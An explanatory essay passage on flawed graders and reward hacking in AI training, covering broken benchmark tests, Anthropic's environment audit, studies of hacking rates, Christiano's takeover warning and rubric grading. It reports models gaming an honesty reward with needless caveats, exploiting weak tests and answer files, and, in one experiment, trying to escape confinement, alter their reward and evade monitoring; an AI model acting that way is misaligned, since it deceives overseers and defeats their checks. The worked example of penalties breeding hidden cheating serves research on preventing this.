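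OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 public problems are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the broken problems had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. Human reviewers identified weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the whole set, while a review that relied mostly on AI agents did so in 4.1%. The best models had passed 80.3% of the problems, so if only about 70% were sound, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

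Both sets test finished models, but developers build many training tasks the same way, from real bugs and the tests that came with their fixes. In training, a test that is too strict often only wastes computation, because every attempt fails and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. It does more harm if a few attempts pass by guessing the expected function name, since training then reinforces the guess. A test that is too weak is worse still, because it rewards incomplete work from the start.

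### What happens when a model trains on faulty graders?

Anthropic has given an unusually detailed account of such problems in its own training. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) responded to several incidents in which Claude models accessed real computer systems without permission during security tests. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), a Spanish news report on the statement, one reward was supposed to encourage honesty, but the model Mythos Preview learned to earn it by adding many caveats. The model also addressed comments to a "reviewer" in tasks that had none. In February 2026 the company went back to a version from three days earlier, changed the training environment and continued from there.

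By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and reviewed them. More than 10% had a problem. That figure includes broken tasks and configuration errors as well as loopholes, so the share a model could exploit was probably smaller. The review also found that human reviewers had dismissed some genuine warnings as false alarms.

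The company then deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments that had allowed reward hacking. In simulated tests, this model tried to break out of its restricted environment, attack other systems, change its own reward function and avoid monitoring. Anthropic's released models did none of this in the same tests. The experiment suggests that a bad grader can affect a model's behavior beyond the task it grades, whereas a robot arm that learns to hover in front of a socket has learned little that would matter in other tasks. The experiment doesn't show what a few faulty environments among thousands would do.

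Smaller experiments support this. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured how often models exploited the tests in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, after training on a different task that allowed cheating. For one model with seven billion parameters, the rate rose from 3% before this training to 38% after it. For another, the rate was still 3% after training on written examples, then rose to 17% after reinforcement learning.

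But reward hacking doesn't always appear. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training runs with deliberately flawed graders. The researchers could not produce high rates of hacking in any run within their budget, and the models learned to exploit the flaws about five times more slowly than they learned the task. Some of the apparent hacks were real attempts at the task with bugs that the tests had missed. A designer who only counts high-scoring wrong solutions could therefore mistake poor tests for reward hacking.

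Training settings also matter, as they did for robots. *SimHack* (2026) reports that in coding experiments, the same starting model followed very different paths to hacking depending on how researchers trained it. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of sampled attempts exploit the grader. It uses a few earlier runs to predict the onset in a new run, so that developers can choose safer tasks beforehand. In follow-up runs, these choices delayed hacking. At present, researchers mostly look for hacks, change the training to stop them, and look again. This is much the same trial and error as in robotics, except that they are revising a grader.

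### Christiano's warning

Christiano argued in November 2026 that this loop may not be enough. According to Rob Wiblin's introduction to Christiano's lectures in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Christiano thinks the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high.

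A simple example shows how a penalty could have this effect. Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass, including an undetected cheat, −1 for a cheat that the monitor catches, and 0 for an honest failure. An honest attempt at a hard task passes 5% of the time, so its average reward is 0.05. If the monitor catches 90% of obvious cheats and 30% of well-hidden ones, the average reward is −0.8 for an obvious cheat and 0.4 for a hidden one. Training will then remove the obvious cheating and make hidden cheating more common if the model ever tries it. A larger penalty would help here, since at −3 a hidden cheat would average −0.2, but it would also punish honest attempts more heavily when the monitor flags them by mistake.

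Tests of finished models give this concern some support. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, describes CheatBench, a test in which researchers at the Center for AI Safety gave leading models very difficult tasks and left a file with the answer where the models could find it. The models took such shortcuts in 48.2% to 81.5% of trials. But nobody had told them not to use the file, so some of these cases may be closer to poor judgement than to cheating. Barber and Denain report that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, though it remained a top concern for their interviewees.

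### Tasks that no program can check

Other researchers point to what this kind of training has not achieved. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, although performance on checkable tasks was still improving exponentially.

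Reward design is a plausible explanation. A pass-or-fail reward needs a way to check results thousands of times a day, and nobody has a program that recognises a good research idea. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy likewise argues, in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, that tasks are easier to automate when they are easier to verify.

Mathematics shows how far a model can get with a good grader. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones, so a model can't earn the reward with an argument that merely sounds convincing. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano says that AI brought more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than there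 had been in the previous decade.

Agents are also improving at tasks that are harder to check. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano cited a test based on freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems completed fewer than 2% of the jobs acceptably a year earlier and now complete around 40%. This doesn't contradict Kapoor and colleagues, because the gap between checkable and less checkable tasks can grow while performance improves on both. But it suggests that the lack of a perfect grader slows progress without preventing it, either because skills carry over from checkable tasks or because developers have found usable graders for less checkable ones.

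### Can rubrics reach the rest?

Rubrics are the most direct attempt to build such graders. An expert writes down what a good answer contains, and a language model awards points for each item. For a memo on whether to approve an expense claim, the rubric might give 3 points for the correct total, 2 for noticing a missing receipt and 1 for a clear recommendation. The rubric replaces one vague judgement with several narrower ones. It also gives partial credit, so the model being trained can learn even when no attempt is perfect.

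It also brings back familiar problems, because someone has to choose the items and their weights for every task, as with the eight terms for the charger. With the weights above, a memo with the wrong total can still earn half the points. The designer could make the other points depend on the correct total, as Masud and colleagues recommend for failed tests, but this works only where one item is clearly essential and easy to check.

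Items that describe what good work usually looks like are the easiest to exploit. An expert might add a point for acknowledging uncertainty, because careful writers do so. A model can earn that point by putting a caveat in every sentence, much as Mythos Preview did with its honesty reward. Changing the item to "mentions only the uncertainties that affect the decision" would better match what the expert wants, but the grading model would then have to identify those uncertainties.

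The grading model also makes mistakes. If it judges each of five items correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right for only 77% of answers. Consistent errors, such as a preference for confident language, do more damage than random ones, just as they do when people judge video clips. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was rumoured to have a "universal verifier" that would make reinforcement learning work in every field, but The Decoder reported that nothing concrete had appeared by April 2026. Until something like it exists, experts have to write rubrics for each field and read the answers to check that higher scores still mean better work.
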